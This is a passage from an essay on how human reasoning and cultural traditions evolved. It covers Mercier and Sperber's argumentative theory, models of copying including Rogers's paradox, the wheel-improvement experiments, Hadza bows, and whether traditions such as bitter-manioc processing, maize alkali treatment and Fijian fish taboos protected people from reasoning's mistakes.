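Other results suggest that people do try to correct themselves. Wim De Neys points out that people take longer over problems where logic conflicts with their beliefs, though they often get them wrong. Edward Stupple and Linden Ball add that people spend longest on invalid arguments with believable conclusions, although anyone who only wanted support for those conclusions could find it quickly. Mercier and Sperber answer that the participants were following instructions to judge the logic, and that most of them failed. People apparently notice a conflict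 more often than they resolve it. This fits neither account well, since an ability that evolved to correct mistakes ought to resolve more of these conflicts, and one that evolved only to defend first answers shouldn't be slowed down by them.

People may not need reasoning to correct most of their mistakes. Khlentzos and Stevenson give the example of someone who eats river mussels safely for four days, concludes that they are good to eat, and then falls ill. Mercier and Sperber think intuition can usually correct such beliefs, because every complex animal has to cope with perceptions that contradict its memories.

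Research on apes supports this. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, suggests that humans and other animals use inference to form an accurate and coherent picture of the world. Melis cites *Chimpanzees Rationally Revise Their Beliefs*, in which Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues report that chimpanzees looking for food changed their choice when stronger evidence pointed elsewhere. If chimpanzees can do this without exchanging reasons, the need to correct beliefs doesn't explain why humans evolved a special ability to reason, which helps Mercier and Sperber's case. But Melis also argues that one can take premises to support a conclusion without reflecting on them. If chimpanzees do that, a basic part of what Mercier and Sperber call reasoning may be older than argument.

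If reasoning evolved for planning, people should reason particularly well about their own future actions and think of what might go wrong as readily as what might go right. Darcia Narvaez suggests that our ancestors had to decide when to move to the next foraging ground and work out why a hunt had failed. Mercier and Sperber reply that imagination, planning and choosing what to do are separate from reasoning as they define it. Mercier makes a similar point about decoupling, the ability to consider an idea without treating it as true. Planners need this ability, but people also use it to work out what others think and mean, usually quickly and without effort.

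These replies rely heavily on the definition of reasoning. A hunter who asks why the hunt failed and weighs several possible reasons is reasoning even in Mercier and Sperber's sense. Researchers could test the planning theory by comparing how even-handedly people reason about private plans and about opinions they expect to defend. The experiments described so far don't make that comparison, so the theory remains largely untested.

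### Justifying oneself and acting together

Mercier and Sperber think people also evolved to reason so that they could justify their actions. If this were the main function of reasoning, people should be much better at finding reasons for their own conduct than at explaining why a claim is true. No experiment described so far directly compares these two abilities. But groups do well on logic puzzles, which don't require anyone to justify their conduct, and this is easier to explain if reasoning evolved for argument.

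Terry Connolly, Jochen Reb and their colleagues tested how an audience affects choices like the one between the beers. The inferior third option again had more influence when participants had to justify their choice to other people. Its influence disappeared when the researchers got them to think about regret, so that they had to justify the choice to themselves. People do seem to look for different reasons when they have an audience, as we would expect from both of Mercier and Sperber's functions. But the participants who thought about regret reasoned better without an audience. Mercier and Sperber answer that avoiding regret needn't involve reasoning in their sense, which is a weak reply if people avoid regret by justifying a choice to themselves.

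Dogramaci also asks how justification could help anyone if the reasons people give are often not their real motives. He thinks that saying we give reasons to manage our reputations doesn't explain the benefit, just as saying we sleep in order to rest doesn't explain the benefit of sleep. Mercier and Sperber answer that reasons let others know what to expect. This works only if people usually act in line with the reasons they have given, which researchers could measure.

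Jean-Louis Dessalles thinks people argue to show off how good they are at detecting lies and errors. He remarks that scholars would be less keen to comment on each other's articles if the journal left out their names. His theory predicts that people will look for impressive arguments, but they generally settle for passable ones. Mercier and Sperber therefore compare reasoning to a crow's tail, which is drab but useful, rather than a peacock's.

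Other theories connect reasoning with cooperation. According to Carnegie Mellon University, the philosopher Andy Norman proposes that reason evolved to align people's mental states with the world and with each other, so that they could, for example, hunt together. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* (O'Madagain and Tomasello, 2021) also links giving reasons to shared intentionality, the ability to pursue goals together. David Pietraszewski argues that people use agreement and disagreement to show whose side they are on. If so, who is arguing should matter as much as what they say.

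Some of these theories imply that reasoning evolved because it benefited groups. In *The enduring enigma of reason*, the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes disputes Mercier and Sperber's claim that reasoning must be an adaptation of individuals, and their view that myside bias is an adaptation. Mercier and Sperber had argued in 2011 that a benefit to the group isn't enough to show that selection between groups produced reasoning. People rarely reason to improve laws or invent techniques, and much more often reason to settle everyday disputes, such as who forgot to close the door.

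If reasoning evolved mainly to bring people into agreement, people should be satisfied once they agree, even on a wrong answer, and a lone dissenter should tend to give way. If it evolved to persuade wary listeners, one person with a good argument should be able to win the others over. The Japanese pairs who went along with each other's estimates fit the first prediction, while the Swiss students who converted their whole group on the Linda puzzle fit the second. The results may differ because the answer to the Linda puzzle can be proved, which gives the others something to check. Early humans deciding where to hunt would seldom have had a proof, and without one it would be hard to tell whether they were persuading each other or just conforming.

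## How can a practice improve when nobody understands why it works?

Early humans who couldn't prove where the best hunting was could still notice who came home with meat and copy them. Researchers who study cultural evolution think much of human knowledge grew this way. For this to work, people have to do things slightly differently, by accident or as an experiment, and learners have to copy accurately enough for helpful changes to survive. The results also depend heavily on whom they copy.

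### Copying the successful

Suppose a few bakers in a village make better bread by leaving their dough to rise overnight. If each apprentice copies one baker at random, the method will be about as common among the apprentices as it was among the bakers, so the village's bread won't improve overall.

Now suppose that each apprentice tastes the bread of two bakers and copies the baker whose bread is better. An apprentice misses the overnight method only if neither baker uses it, so if a share *p* of bakers use it, the share among apprentices is 1 − (1 − *p*)². If 1% of bakers use the method at first, about 2% use it after one round of copying, 4% after two, and 92% after eight.

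The method spreads that fast only if apprentices can taste the difference. If it improves the bread so little that an apprentice comparing loaves made with and without it picks the better one only 51% of the time, it takes about 230 rounds to spread from 1% of bakers to half of them. If each round is a 25-year generation, that is more than 5,000 years. Selective copying is therefore very weak when a method's benefits are faint or come late.

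Learners often can't judge skill directly, so they also look at whom other people watch and listen to. In 2001 Henrich and Francisco Gil-White proposed that prestige comes from this way of choosing whom to learn from. Learners defer to the best hunters and cooks in exchange for time near them, and that deference shows newcomers whom to copy. The signal is useful but crude, because a boy who copies everything the best hunter does will copy his lucky charm as well as his way of holding the bow.

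### Copying the majority

Conformist transmission means copying the most common variant more often than its frequency alone would predict. Suppose each learner looks at three people chosen at random and does what most of them do. If a share *p* of the population has a practice, the chance that all three have it is *p*³, and the chance that exactly two do is 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding these gives the practice's new share:

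3*p*² − 2*p*³

A good practice held by 70% of people rises to 78.4%, while one held by 40% falls to 35.2%. Repeating the rule widens the gap:

| Rounds of copying | Practice that starts at 70% | Practice that starts at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 28.4% |
| 3 | 96.0% | 19.7% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 10.1% |

The rule works the same way whether or not the practice is good, so it corrects errors when more than half of the population is right and spreads them when more than half is wrong. Groups that vote on the four-card problem fail for the same reason, since most of their members initially choose the wrong cards.

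Conformity also can't start an improvement. A new method used by 1% of people would drop to 0.03% after one round, so something else, such as copying successful people, has to spread it to more than half the population. After that, conformity helps to preserve it. If careless copying has cut the share of people using a good practice from 100% to 90%, the majority rule brings it back to 97%. This may be why theorists have reached different conclusions. Henrich and Boyd found in 1998 that natural selection favours conformist learning under a broad range of conditions, whereas Eriksson and colleagues found in 2007 that conformity hinders cumulative cultural evolution, which depends on a steady supply of new variants.

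A learner can be influenced by a majority without being a conformist in this sense. Someone with a 65% chance of adopting a practice that 70% of people follow has clearly learned from others, but if everyone learned that way, the practice would become less common.

### Why copying alone may gain nothing

The anthropologist Alan Rogers showed in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988) that a species doesn't necessarily do better by taking up copying, even though copying takes less effort than finding things out. He imagined an animal called the snerdwump, which lives in a world with two possible states and has one right behaviour for each. Some snerdwumps make the effort to find out which state the world is in, while others copy a random member of the previous generation.

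Suppose the right behaviour earns a snerdwump 10 points and the wrong one loses it 10. Investigating always reveals the right behaviour but uses up 5 points, so an investigator ends up with 5. In each generation there is a 20% chance that the world gets reshuffled, after which each behaviour is equally likely to be right and old information is worth nothing on average. The first copier copies somebody who was right a generation ago, which uses up no points. There is an 80% chance that the world hasn't been reshuffled since, so copying earns 8 points on average. This is more than investigating earns, so natural selection spreads copying.

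As copiers become common, they increasingly copy each other, and their information gets older. If a share *p* of the population copies, the chance that a copied behaviour goes back to an investigator exactly *t* generations ago is *p*^(*t*−1) × (1 − *p*). The chance that nothing has disturbed the world since then is 0.8^*t*. Adding up over all values of *t* gives the copier's average score:

10 × 0.8(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − 0.8*p*)

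| Share of population copying | Copier's average score | Investigator's score |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 8.0 | 5 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 5 |
| 75% | 5.0 | 5 |
| 90% | 2.9 | 5 |

Copying spreads until three-quarters of the population does it, then stops because copiers no longer score higher than investigators. By then everybody averages 5 points, the same as before anyone copied. Selection has favoured copying without making the population better off, a result known as Rogers's paradox.

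Rogers points out that the result holds however copiers choose whom to learn from, so choosing better people to copy doesn't solve the problem by itself. If they choose well, copying can become more common before it loses its advantage, but it still spreads until that happens.

Being selective about when to copy does help. *Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposes a learner who copies first and investigates only if the copied behaviour turns out badly. Suppose every snerdwump does this and loses 1 point for checking. Half of all reshuffles leave the world as it was, so the inherited behaviour fails only 10% of the time. The average score is then 10 − 1 − (0.1 × 5), or 8.5 points, well above 5.

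Culture helps the snerdwumps in this example because each of them still uses some judgement of their own. They don't need to know why a behaviour works, but they do have to notice when it doesn't. A baker can tell when bread has gone wrong, but people who eat badly processed manioc may not feel the effects for years, so this kind of checking would protect them poorly.

Rogers concluded that if human culture is adaptive, it must be because of something his model left out. Besides critical learning, the model left out accumulation. Its snerdwumps have only two behaviours to choose from, so no generation can build on what the last one achieved.

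### The wheel experiment

In an experiment published in 2019, Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Robert Boyd and Alex Mesoudi tested whether people can improve a device over several generations without understanding it any better. Some researchers attribute human technology to our ability to reason about causes, which lets a clever person invent and refine a tool within a lifetime. Derex and his colleagues favour the view that tools such as bows and kayaks are too complicated for one person to develop this way, and that people improved them by keeping small changes that worked.

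The experiment used a wheel with four spokes that rolled down a sloping track one metre long. Each spoke carried a weight that could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ (20,736) possible arrangements. The wheel's speed depends on two things. It speeds up more easily when the weights are close to the axle, and it gets a better start when its centre of mass is high and towards the downhill side. These conflict, because raising the centre of mass means moving some weight outwards.

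Students in Lille worked in 14 chains of five. Each had five tries at making the wheel faster, and everyone but the first in a chain could see the previous student's last two arrangements and their speeds. Students earned money for their own results and for the next student's. Afterwards they looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster, or whether the two would be equally fast.

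The average speed rose from 123.6 metres an hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth, against a maximum of about 154. Understanding did not improve. Students averaged 4.6 right answers out of ten in the first generation and 4.5 in the fifth, where guessing would have given 3.3. In *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*, Derex told Scientific American that the students "had no clue about why it works".

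The researchers then ran 14 more chains in which students also wrote down a theory of what made the wheel fast and passed it on. Speed rose at about the same rate, and understanding again barely changed. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, 15 received one about keeping the weights close to the axle, 17 one about the centre of mass, only six both ideas, and 18 something irrelevant.

Inheriting a partial theory narrowed what people tried. Students who had read about keeping the weights close to the wheel's axis mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than others on test questions about that principle and worse on questions about the centre of mass. Students who had read about the centre of mass showed the reverse. With only two principles, the gain and the loss cancelled out. A bow involves many more, so a maker who inherits a true explanation of one could overlook all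 the rest.

Mercier and Sperber expect inherited reasons to support good decisions, and these did, up to a point. The students who inherited a partial theory had a correct reason for what they built, but it gave them no reason to consider anything else.

Nobody in the experiment had all 25 tries to themselves, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from passing the wheel along and how much from the number of attempts. One person with 25 tries might have built an equally fast wheel, and might also have come to understand it.

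### How much did the students understand?

The anthropologist Olivier Morin praised the experiment but objected to the conclusion some people drew from it. "Learners do not tinker at random to produce pointless techniques," he told Scientific American. The students had mostly avoided arrangements that would have slowed the wheel down. Derex and his colleagues also noticed this and wrote that such intuitions certainly sped up the improvement. So the students had some useful sense of how wheels behave, though it didn't grow from one generation to the next.

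A team in Lyon doubted that students' understanding had failed to grow. In their post *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, they explain that "no difference" was a wrong answer to all ten questions in the test. Students who assumed that each answer must be right about a third of the time would have lost points by choosing it. This should have lowered scores in every generation, so it can't by itself explain why they stayed flat, but it made any growth in understanding harder to detect. Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues (2021), in *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture*, rebuilt the wheel and wrote longer tests without that option. This time understanding rose along with speed.

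The same group later gave people only partial or degraded information about earlier wheels. *Technical reasoning bolsters cumulative technological culture through convergent transformations* reports that the wheels still improved and grew more alike across generations, and that understanding also increased. If people can reach similar solutions from poor information, they must be reconstructing part of what they learn, as Sperber's theory of cultural attraction would predict.

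Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, ran the task with 90 people in Gothenburg and measured understanding with both the original kind of test and written theories, which they marked from 0 to 4. Test scores were unrelated to how fast people's wheels were. But the theories improved over the first four generations, and people with better theories built faster wheels. The researchers conclude that the original test was flawed because it asked people who had practised building wheels to compare pictures of them.

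Their alternative measure is also flawed, because everyone after the first generation had read the previous person's theory, and anyone who wrote a good theory may have copied part of it. People can repeat a correct sentence about the centre of mass without understanding it, which might be why those who wrote better theories didn't score better on the test.

These studies all test whether understanding rises with speed, so they can't show whether one causes the other. In *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution of technology*, Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex instead controlled how much there was to understand. They recruited 900 people online for two experiments. Some adjusted a simulated wheel and watched it roll. Others moved four sliders that followed the same hidden rules, without being told about a wheel. For a third of the participants, the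 researchers shuffled the payoffs, so there was no pattern to discover and these participants could improve only by keeping a lucky arrangement.

Payoffs rose across generations even for the people with shuffled payoffs, by about 1.3 pence per generation in one experiment and 1.0 in the other, on a scale that went up to 40. This is the clearest evidence that improvement doesn't require understanding, but the result is modest, because anyone who keeps the best of several random draws and tries again will tend to do better.

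People did considerably better when there was a pattern to find. In the first experiment this was partly luck, because many beginners set all four sliders to the same position, which happens to work well for a wheel with equal weights. To remove this head start, Saral and colleagues made one weight heavier in the second experiment and asked for the slowest wheel that would still roll. People still earned about 4 pence more per try when there was a pattern, but nearly all of that advantage came from the first three generations. After that, the best arrangements lay close to ones that didn't roll at all, so a rough idea of what worked no longer helped.

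Knowing that the sliders belonged to a wheel did not affect how much people earned. This counts against the Lyon team's view that a special ability to reason about physical objects drives technological progress. People seem to have done just as well by noticing which changes increased their earnings.

### Hadza bows

Students who spend 20 minutes with an odd wheel may not resemble people who depend on their tools. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood therefore studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. According to Arizona State University's *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies* (2021), more than 95% of Hadza men own a bow, and boys begin imitating their elders' bow-making at age three. Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues (2017) found that Hadza bows transfer about 70% of their stored energy to the arrow, about the same as modern recurve bows.

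Harris and Wood interviewed 64 skilled bow makers, aged 15 to 77, from five camps. They asked what small changes would do to the arrow's speed or the noise of the shot. One question was whether the arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if there were more space between the string and the inside of the bow. They then compared the answers with what engineers and experimenters have found.

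The bow makers understood only some of these trade-offs, and some of their design choices seemed to follow custom more than performance. Older men knew no more than younger ones, and nobody stood out as an expert on the mechanics. If people learned how bows work by making and using them, a man of 70 should understand more than a boy of 15. The lack of any such trend is stronger evidence for the cultural account than the gaps in the men's knowledge.

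An interview may still miss what a craftsman knows, because he can feel that a bow is wrong and shave the right place without being able to predict the effect of a change that a stranger describes. The Gothenburg team's complaint about the wheel test applies here too. The study also cannot show how the bow first became so good, because earlier makers may have understood things that their descendants no longer need to know. Harris considers the two explanations compatible and says that the men seemed to rely on causal knowledge for some parts of the design.

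Even imitation may take some understanding. *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* reviews research on tool use and concludes that people need causal understanding to reproduce what others do with tools. A boy copying his father's bow has to see that the thickness of the wood matters and the colour of the bark doesn't, though he doesn't need to understand the whole bow.

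### The collective brain

If improvements come partly from luck, a population with more people should find more of them. Suppose each person has a one in a thousand lifetime chance of stumbling on a better way to string a bow. In an isolated band of 100 people, the chance that anybody finds it within a generation is about 10%. Among 5,000 people in touch with each other, it is over 99%. Larger populations also lose fewer skills. If each master of a rare skill has an even chance of finding an apprentice, a skill with one master has a 50% chance of dying out, while one with five masters has only a 3% chance.

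Henrich and his colleague Michael Muthukrishna call such a network of people a collective brain. They argue that its power depends on how many people it includes, how well connected they are and how differently they think. In their view, the same person will seem more creative in a larger network, because most inventions recombine ideas that are already circulating. They point out that calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection each occurred independently to several people.

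Some of their evidence comes from American patents between 1880 and 1940. Counties with more people produced more inventions per head, especially if their residents had more varied surnames, which the researchers used as a sign of varied backgrounds. People with the same surname also patented more when they lived in a more diverse county. Inventive people may have moved to such places, so the researchers also looked at immigration driven by accidents such as famines abroad and the routes of new railways.

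Too much connection can keep a group from finding the best solution. When everyone can see what everyone else is doing, a mediocre solution can spread and improve so quickly that a more promising one never catches up. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars manufactured in the United States in 1900. Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range in 1908, and they largely disappeared for a century. Groups that are partly cut off from each other can develop different solutions for long enough to find out which is best. Stubborn people provided a similar benefit in the models where they kept a group from settling too early on a poor option.

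Boyd also cites an experiment he ran with Derex in 2015, in which people built virtual totem poles and had to make tools that made other tools. People who could learn from others had a greater advantage over people working alone when the task was more complicated.

### Do people copy enough?

All of this assumes that people copy readily, as young children do. In 2005 Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten showed children and chimpanzees how to get a reward out of a puzzle box, and included some steps that did nothing. When the box was transparent and these steps were visibly useless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped them, but the three- and four-year-old children kept copying them. Psychologists call this overimitation. It would be a sensible habit for someone learning a practice without understanding why it works, though the children may also have thought that the extra steps were the proper way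 to open the box, or wanted to please the adult.

Adults, by contrast, mostly learn less from others than they should, even though the information is freely available. In *Social information use and social information waste*, Morin, Jacquet and colleagues (2021) reviewed experiments on five kinds of task. They found 45 studies in which people used too little information from others and four in which they used too much. They conclude that theorists of cultural evolution need to balance their emphasis on the power of social influence against this finding.

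*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combines 129 datasets and finds that people move on average 39% of the way towards somebody else's estimate. That is more than the one-fifth that Trouche and colleagues measured for life expectancy, but less than the 50% that would be best if the two people were equally accurate.

Giving advice too little weight reduces accuracy less than it seems to. Suppose two people's estimates are equally accurate, with independent errors, and each has an average squared error of 1. If you give the other person's estimate a weight *w*, your error becomes (1 − *w*)² + *w*², which is 0.50 at the best weight of 50% and 0.52 at 39%. A weight of 39% therefore gives you about 95% of the possible benefit. Even a weight of 20% lowers the error to 0.68, which gives you nearly two-thirds of the benefit. *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice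 in decision-making* reports that people in experiments missed 13% of the accuracy they could have gained from advice.

But an inherited practice may carry the experience of many people. If ten others have each made an equally good, independent estimate, you should give their average a weight of 10/11, or 91%. Somebody who still moved only 39% of the way toward that average would miss about a third of the possible benefit. Treating a tradition as one more person's opinion is therefore a bigger mistake than slightly discounting a friend's advice. The mistake would be smaller if most of the ten had copied the first, as Rogers's snerdwumps do.

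Nobody has fully explained why adults discount what others tell them. In the experiments on missed accuracy, participants discounted advice even when they knew how good the adviser was, so overrating themselves can't be the full explanation. *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information in lab studies* casts doubt on the idea that people avoid copying because it feels risky. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* offers a model in which people who stick to their own view are less accurate but gain influence, because others want to hear a variety of opinions. Mercier and Sperber's epistemic vigilance is another possible explanation, since a listener who discounts every claim a little is harder to exploit.

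How much people rely on others' judgments seems to depend heavily on age. In an experiment in *Social influence in adolescence as a double-edged sword*, ten-year-olds gave somebody else's estimate about as much weight as their own, while twenty-year-olds gave their own four times as much weight as the other person's. People may therefore take in most of their culture while they are young and have few opinions to defend, then become harder to influence. An apprentice who has never made a bow has no first estimate to stick to, so experiments that ask adults to guess a number before they hear someone else's guess may underestimate how much people copy when they learn a craft.

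Some reluctance to copy is also useful, because a population in which nobody tried their own ideas would never find anything new. In all three wheel experiments, people often did worse on their first try than the person before them, apparently because they tried an idea of their own before going back to what they had inherited.

Henrich's stronger claim is that natural selection has led people to trust inherited practices over their own intuitions and experience. This describes the children at the puzzle box fairly well, but it is harder to reconcile with the evidence on adults who have already formed a view, and those adults decide whether a household keeps putting ash in the corn meal.

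## Have traditions protected people from mistakes that reasoning would have caused?

A useful tradition doesn't protect people from bad reasoning if they can easily see how it helps them, because thinking about it will only make them keep it. To support his strong claim, Henrich needs cases in which a practice protected people, they couldn't tell how, and anyone who thought it over would probably have dropped it or changed it for the worse. His best-known examples are processing bitter manioc, adding ash or lime to maize, Fijian rules about eating fish during pregnancy, and divination by hunters and rice farmers. Researchers have measured much more in some of these cases than in others.

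### Bitter manioc

Manioc, or cassava, is a starchy root that Amazonian peoples domesticated. The plant defends itself against insects and other animals with a compound called linamarin, which its cells store apart from an enzyme that breaks it down. Grating or chewing the root mixes the two. The enzyme turns linamarin into an unstable compound called a cyanohydrin, which gives off hydrogen cyanide, a poison that evaporates easily. According to *Processing techniques to reduce toxicity and antinutrients of cassava*, pounding or crushing is the most effective way to remove linamarin, because it brings linamarin into contact with the enzyme.

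The University of Notre Dame essay reprints Henrich's description of how the Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon prepare the root. Women scrape and grate it, then wash the pulp to separate the liquid, starch and fibre. They boil the liquid to make a drink, and leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The chemistry suggests that grating breaks open the cells so the enzyme can start working, washing carries some of the poison into the liquid, and boiling the liquid drives off hydrogen cyanide. The two-day wait would then give the remaining linamarin and cyanohydrins time to break down, and baking would remove more of the gas.

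All this takes Tukanoan women about a quarter of their day. Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the work is meant to remove the bitter taste, and finds that boiling does this much faster. Boiling also prevents the vomiting and diarrhoea that raw manioc causes, so she has good reason to think her recipe is better. But boiling drives off only the hydrogen cyanide that has already formed. Banea, Poulter and Rosling point out in *Shortcuts in cassava processing and risk of dietary cyanide exposure in Zaire* that linamarin and cyanohydrins stay in manioc porridge. In Henrich's story, the mother's family develops symptoms of chronic poisoning years or decades later.

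The mother is hypothetical, but the anthropologist Darna Dufour measured the poison in 14 manioc varieties that Tukanoans grew. *Improving Safety of Cassava Products* (Chiwona-Karltun, Brimer and Jackson, 2022) reports her results. The varieties that Tukanoans called toxic could release roughly 310 to 561 milligrams of cyanide per kilogram of fresh root. The only one they considered safe could release about 170, more than three times the limit of 50 that international food standards set for sweet manioc. Tukanoans grow mainly the toxic kinds even though milder ones are available. Wilson and Dufour (2002), in *Why "Bitter" Cassava?*, suspected that this was partly because toxic plants give better harvests.

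So Tukanoans knew that they were growing a poisonous plant. Henrich's argument requires only that they didn't know which steps they could safely leave out, and that may be true.

### The crop without the recipe

Henrich uses Africa as evidence that the recipe is hard to work out. The Portuguese brought manioc there from South America about four hundred years ago but, he says, did not bring the methods for processing it. The crop grew well in poor soil and became a staple. Chronic cyanide poisoning is still a serious problem in parts of the continent. Henrich accepts that some African groups developed effective methods but says these have spread slowly.

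Chiwona-Karltun and colleagues write instead that rural Africans soon learned to remove the poison from manioc by drying and fermenting the roots. People on the west coast may have drawn on what they already knew about toxic yams. Slave ships often carried manioc as food, and some processing methods crossed the Atlantic with them, including the one for making gari, a fermented and roasted meal. In Malawi, women were very good at judging how toxic a root was from its bitter taste. Many preferred the bitter kinds, partly because thieves avoided them and partly because they made finer, whiter flour.

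Africa is a poor test of what people can work out without a tradition, because some farmers received part of the recipe along with the crop and others had experience with similar plants. Poisoning has persisted, which shows that good methods didn't reach everybody or that some people couldn't keep using them. A field study in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, helps explain why people skip steps.

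### Four nights of soaking

Konzo is a disease that suddenly and permanently paralyses the legs, mostly in children and young women. Nzwalo and Cliff (2011), in *Konzo*, counted 6,788 reported cases in Africa up to 2009 and mentioned unofficial reports of 100,000 cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo alone in 2000. It affects people who have eaten little except badly processed bitter manioc for weeks.

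In 1989 Banea and colleagues compared villages in Bandundu, a region of Zaire where konzo was common, with villages in Bas-Zaire, where there was none. Families in Bandundu had once soaked their roots for four or five nights. After a highway to the capital opened in 1975, traders arrived with lorries and asked for roots soaked for only two or three nights, because well-soaked ones fell apart on the journey. When prices were good, women cut the soaking to one or two nights. Of the 50 women interviewed in Bandundu, 58% said they took shortcuts to sell more, and 28% to save time. All 20 women interviewed in Bas-Zaire soaked their roots for at least four nights and regarded this as the absolute minimum, while nobody in Bandundu mentioned a minimum.

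This case seems to support Henrich. People gave up an inherited rule for reasons that made sense to them, and some of their children became paralysed. Banea and colleagues write that health advice in such places might be as simple as "Stick to grandmother's methods."

But the women of Bandundu knew that short-soaked roots caused headaches, vertigo and vomiting within hours. They shortened the soaking because they were very poor and needed cash, and in the dry season most families ate some of the roots they had prepared for sale. They were also reluctant to admit it. Interviewed alone, 47 of the 50 said they soaked the roots their own families ate for three nights, and the shorter soaking came to light only in group discussions. The women of Bas-Zaire were not necessarily more loyal to tradition. They were less poor, and they couldn't make their staple food, a steamed manioc loaf, from roots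 that were still hard.

Banea and colleagues also had two village women prepare roots of the most bitter local variety using three shortcuts, and measured how much poison was left in the flour. The level considered safe is 10 milligrams per kilogram.

| Shortcut | Cyanide the flour could still release (mg/kg) |
|---|---|
| Soaked one night, dried whole for four days | 115 |
| Soaked one night, pounded, dried for part of a day | 26 |
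| Soaked two nights, pounded, dried for a day | 185 |

Someone who had reasoned that longer soaking is safer would have been badly wrong about the pounded roots. After two nights of soaking, the roots were soft, so the small pieces dried fast and the breakdown of linamarin stopped early. Roots soaked for one night were firmer and dried slowly, which gave the enzyme more time to work. The experiment used one batch of roots, so the exact figures mean little, but it is the best evidence in the manioc case that a sensible theory about the process can mislead people.

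Most of the poison in the roots dried whole was in cyanohydrins, which probably disappear during storage and transport. This may be why nobody had reported illness among buyers in the city. A village woman who ate the same roots before they were stored and transported could have been poisoned, even though the roots did not harm her customers.

Diet also helps explain konzo. The body uses sulphur from protein to turn cyanide into a less harmful substance, and manioc roots contain little protein. *Konzo prevention in six villages in the DRC* describes outbreaks in three countries where people of the same ethnic group, living only 5 km from the victims but with better access to fish or meat, had almost no konzo. *Revisiting Konzo Risk Factors in Three Areas Differently Affected by Spastic Paraparesis* (2021) also gives nutrition a prominent role. If Amazonian manioc eaters had more protein than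 the poorest African villagers, then processing doesn't fully explain their good health. Nzwalo and Cliff add that the evidence linking cyanide to konzo comes mostly from comparing communities, and that nobody yet knows how the poison damages the nerves.

### Was it a mistake to skip the steps?

Manioc is also the example Scott Alexander's readers have argued about most. Ben Hoffman's essay in reply, "Reason isn't magic", first questions whether Africans ended up worse off. Manioc grows where other crops fail, and quick processing frees time for other work. Hoffman asks whether anybody has counted the hours saved, or the people who didn't starve, before declaring the change a disaster.

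The women of Bandundu fit this description fairly well, because they knowingly accepted some risk in exchange for cash. But Hoffman's argument combines the decision to grow manioc, which can keep a family from starving, with the decision to skip the processing, which usually just saves time. These become a single decision only when people are too hungry to wait, as they may be in the droughts and crop failures that often precede konzo. A trade also has to be informed. The women knew about the headaches and vomiting, and by 1989 health workers had told them about the suspected link with paralysis, but the women may not have known about that link when the shortcuts began.

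Hoffman also objects that the story compares changing a practice with keeping it, rather than reason with tradition. The Portuguese traders and African farmers were just trying to get by, and it is unfair to expect a day of untrained thought to beat centuries of trial and error. This objection works well against the conclusion that reasoning is dangerous in general, but less well against Henrich, because a cook deciding tonight whether to skip a step has only her own untrained thought to go on.

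The most damaging objection is that Henrich needed an example in which people would have trouble noticing the harm, and he chose one, chronic cyanide poisoning. People respond when they can see the harm. Researchers have developed a simple way of wetting manioc flour that removes much of the remaining cyanide. *Use of the wetting method on cassava flour in three konzo villages* reports that 30–40% of households adopted the method in two villages in Mozambique, where rainfall was normal and there were few or no new cases of konzo. In parts of the Democratic Republic of the Congo where konzo was striking every year, 68–94% of households adopted it.

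Konzo also develops faster than the harm in Henrich's story. Nzwalo and Cliff write that acute poisoning usually shows within four to six hours of a meal, and that konzo follows several weeks of a high-cyanide diet. Some of the damage is harder to see. According to *Children's cognitive impairment associated with cassava cyanide*, schoolchildren in areas with konzo do worse on cognitive measures than children elsewhere, even if they don't have the disease. Poverty might explain part of that difference. But if cyanide is responsible for much of it, even parents who watched their children carefully would have missed the harm.

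Traditional processing can fail during a drought, when people have little else to eat. The plant then makes more poison, sometimes so much that the usual method no longer removes enough. People who had worked out the chemistry developed the wetting method, which may help in those years.

### Maize and pellagra

In 1974 Solomon Katz and his colleagues showed that the ash, lime or lye in Native American maize recipes protects people from pellagra and improves the balance of amino acids. Maize often spread to other continents without this treatment, and pellagra became common among poor people who ate little besides maize, first in southern Europe and later in the American South.

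So we know the practice works and people suffered without it. As with manioc in Africa, though, most of the victims had never had the tradition, so they can't have reasoned their way out of it. We also don't know how opaque the practice was to the people who started it. Where cooks soak whole kernels, alkali loosens the skins and makes the maize easier to grind, so they could have valued it for that without knowing about pellagra. Henrich's cooks, who kept using the ash although they thought it unnecessary, are better evidence for his claim.

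### Fish taboos in Fiji

Henrich's own fieldwork, with Natalie Henrich, is the most thorough study of any of these cases. *The evolution of cultural adaptations* (Henrich and Henrich, 2010) describes three villages on Yasawa Island in Fiji, where reef fish are the main source of protein. Some of these fish carry ciguatera toxins, which microscopic organisms on the reef produce. The toxins build up along the food chain, so large predators tend to have the most. Poisoning causes vomiting, joint pain and strange sensations, such as cold water seeming to burn. The toxins can also harm a foetus and pass to a baby in breast milk. Of 60 adults chosen at random, 58% said they had been poisoned at least once.

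Women in the villages avoid certain foods while pregnant or breastfeeding. When researchers asked them about 17 foods, more than 87% said that pregnant women must not eat moray eel, barracuda, rock cod, shark or sea turtle, all of which can be toxic. Far fewer said this about any other food on the list. When the women named forbidden foods without being given a list, most added red snapper, which is also well known for carrying toxins. Following these rules means giving up a substantial source of food, because the forbidden species made up about 17% of the weight of fish that the villages' spear fishermen caught.

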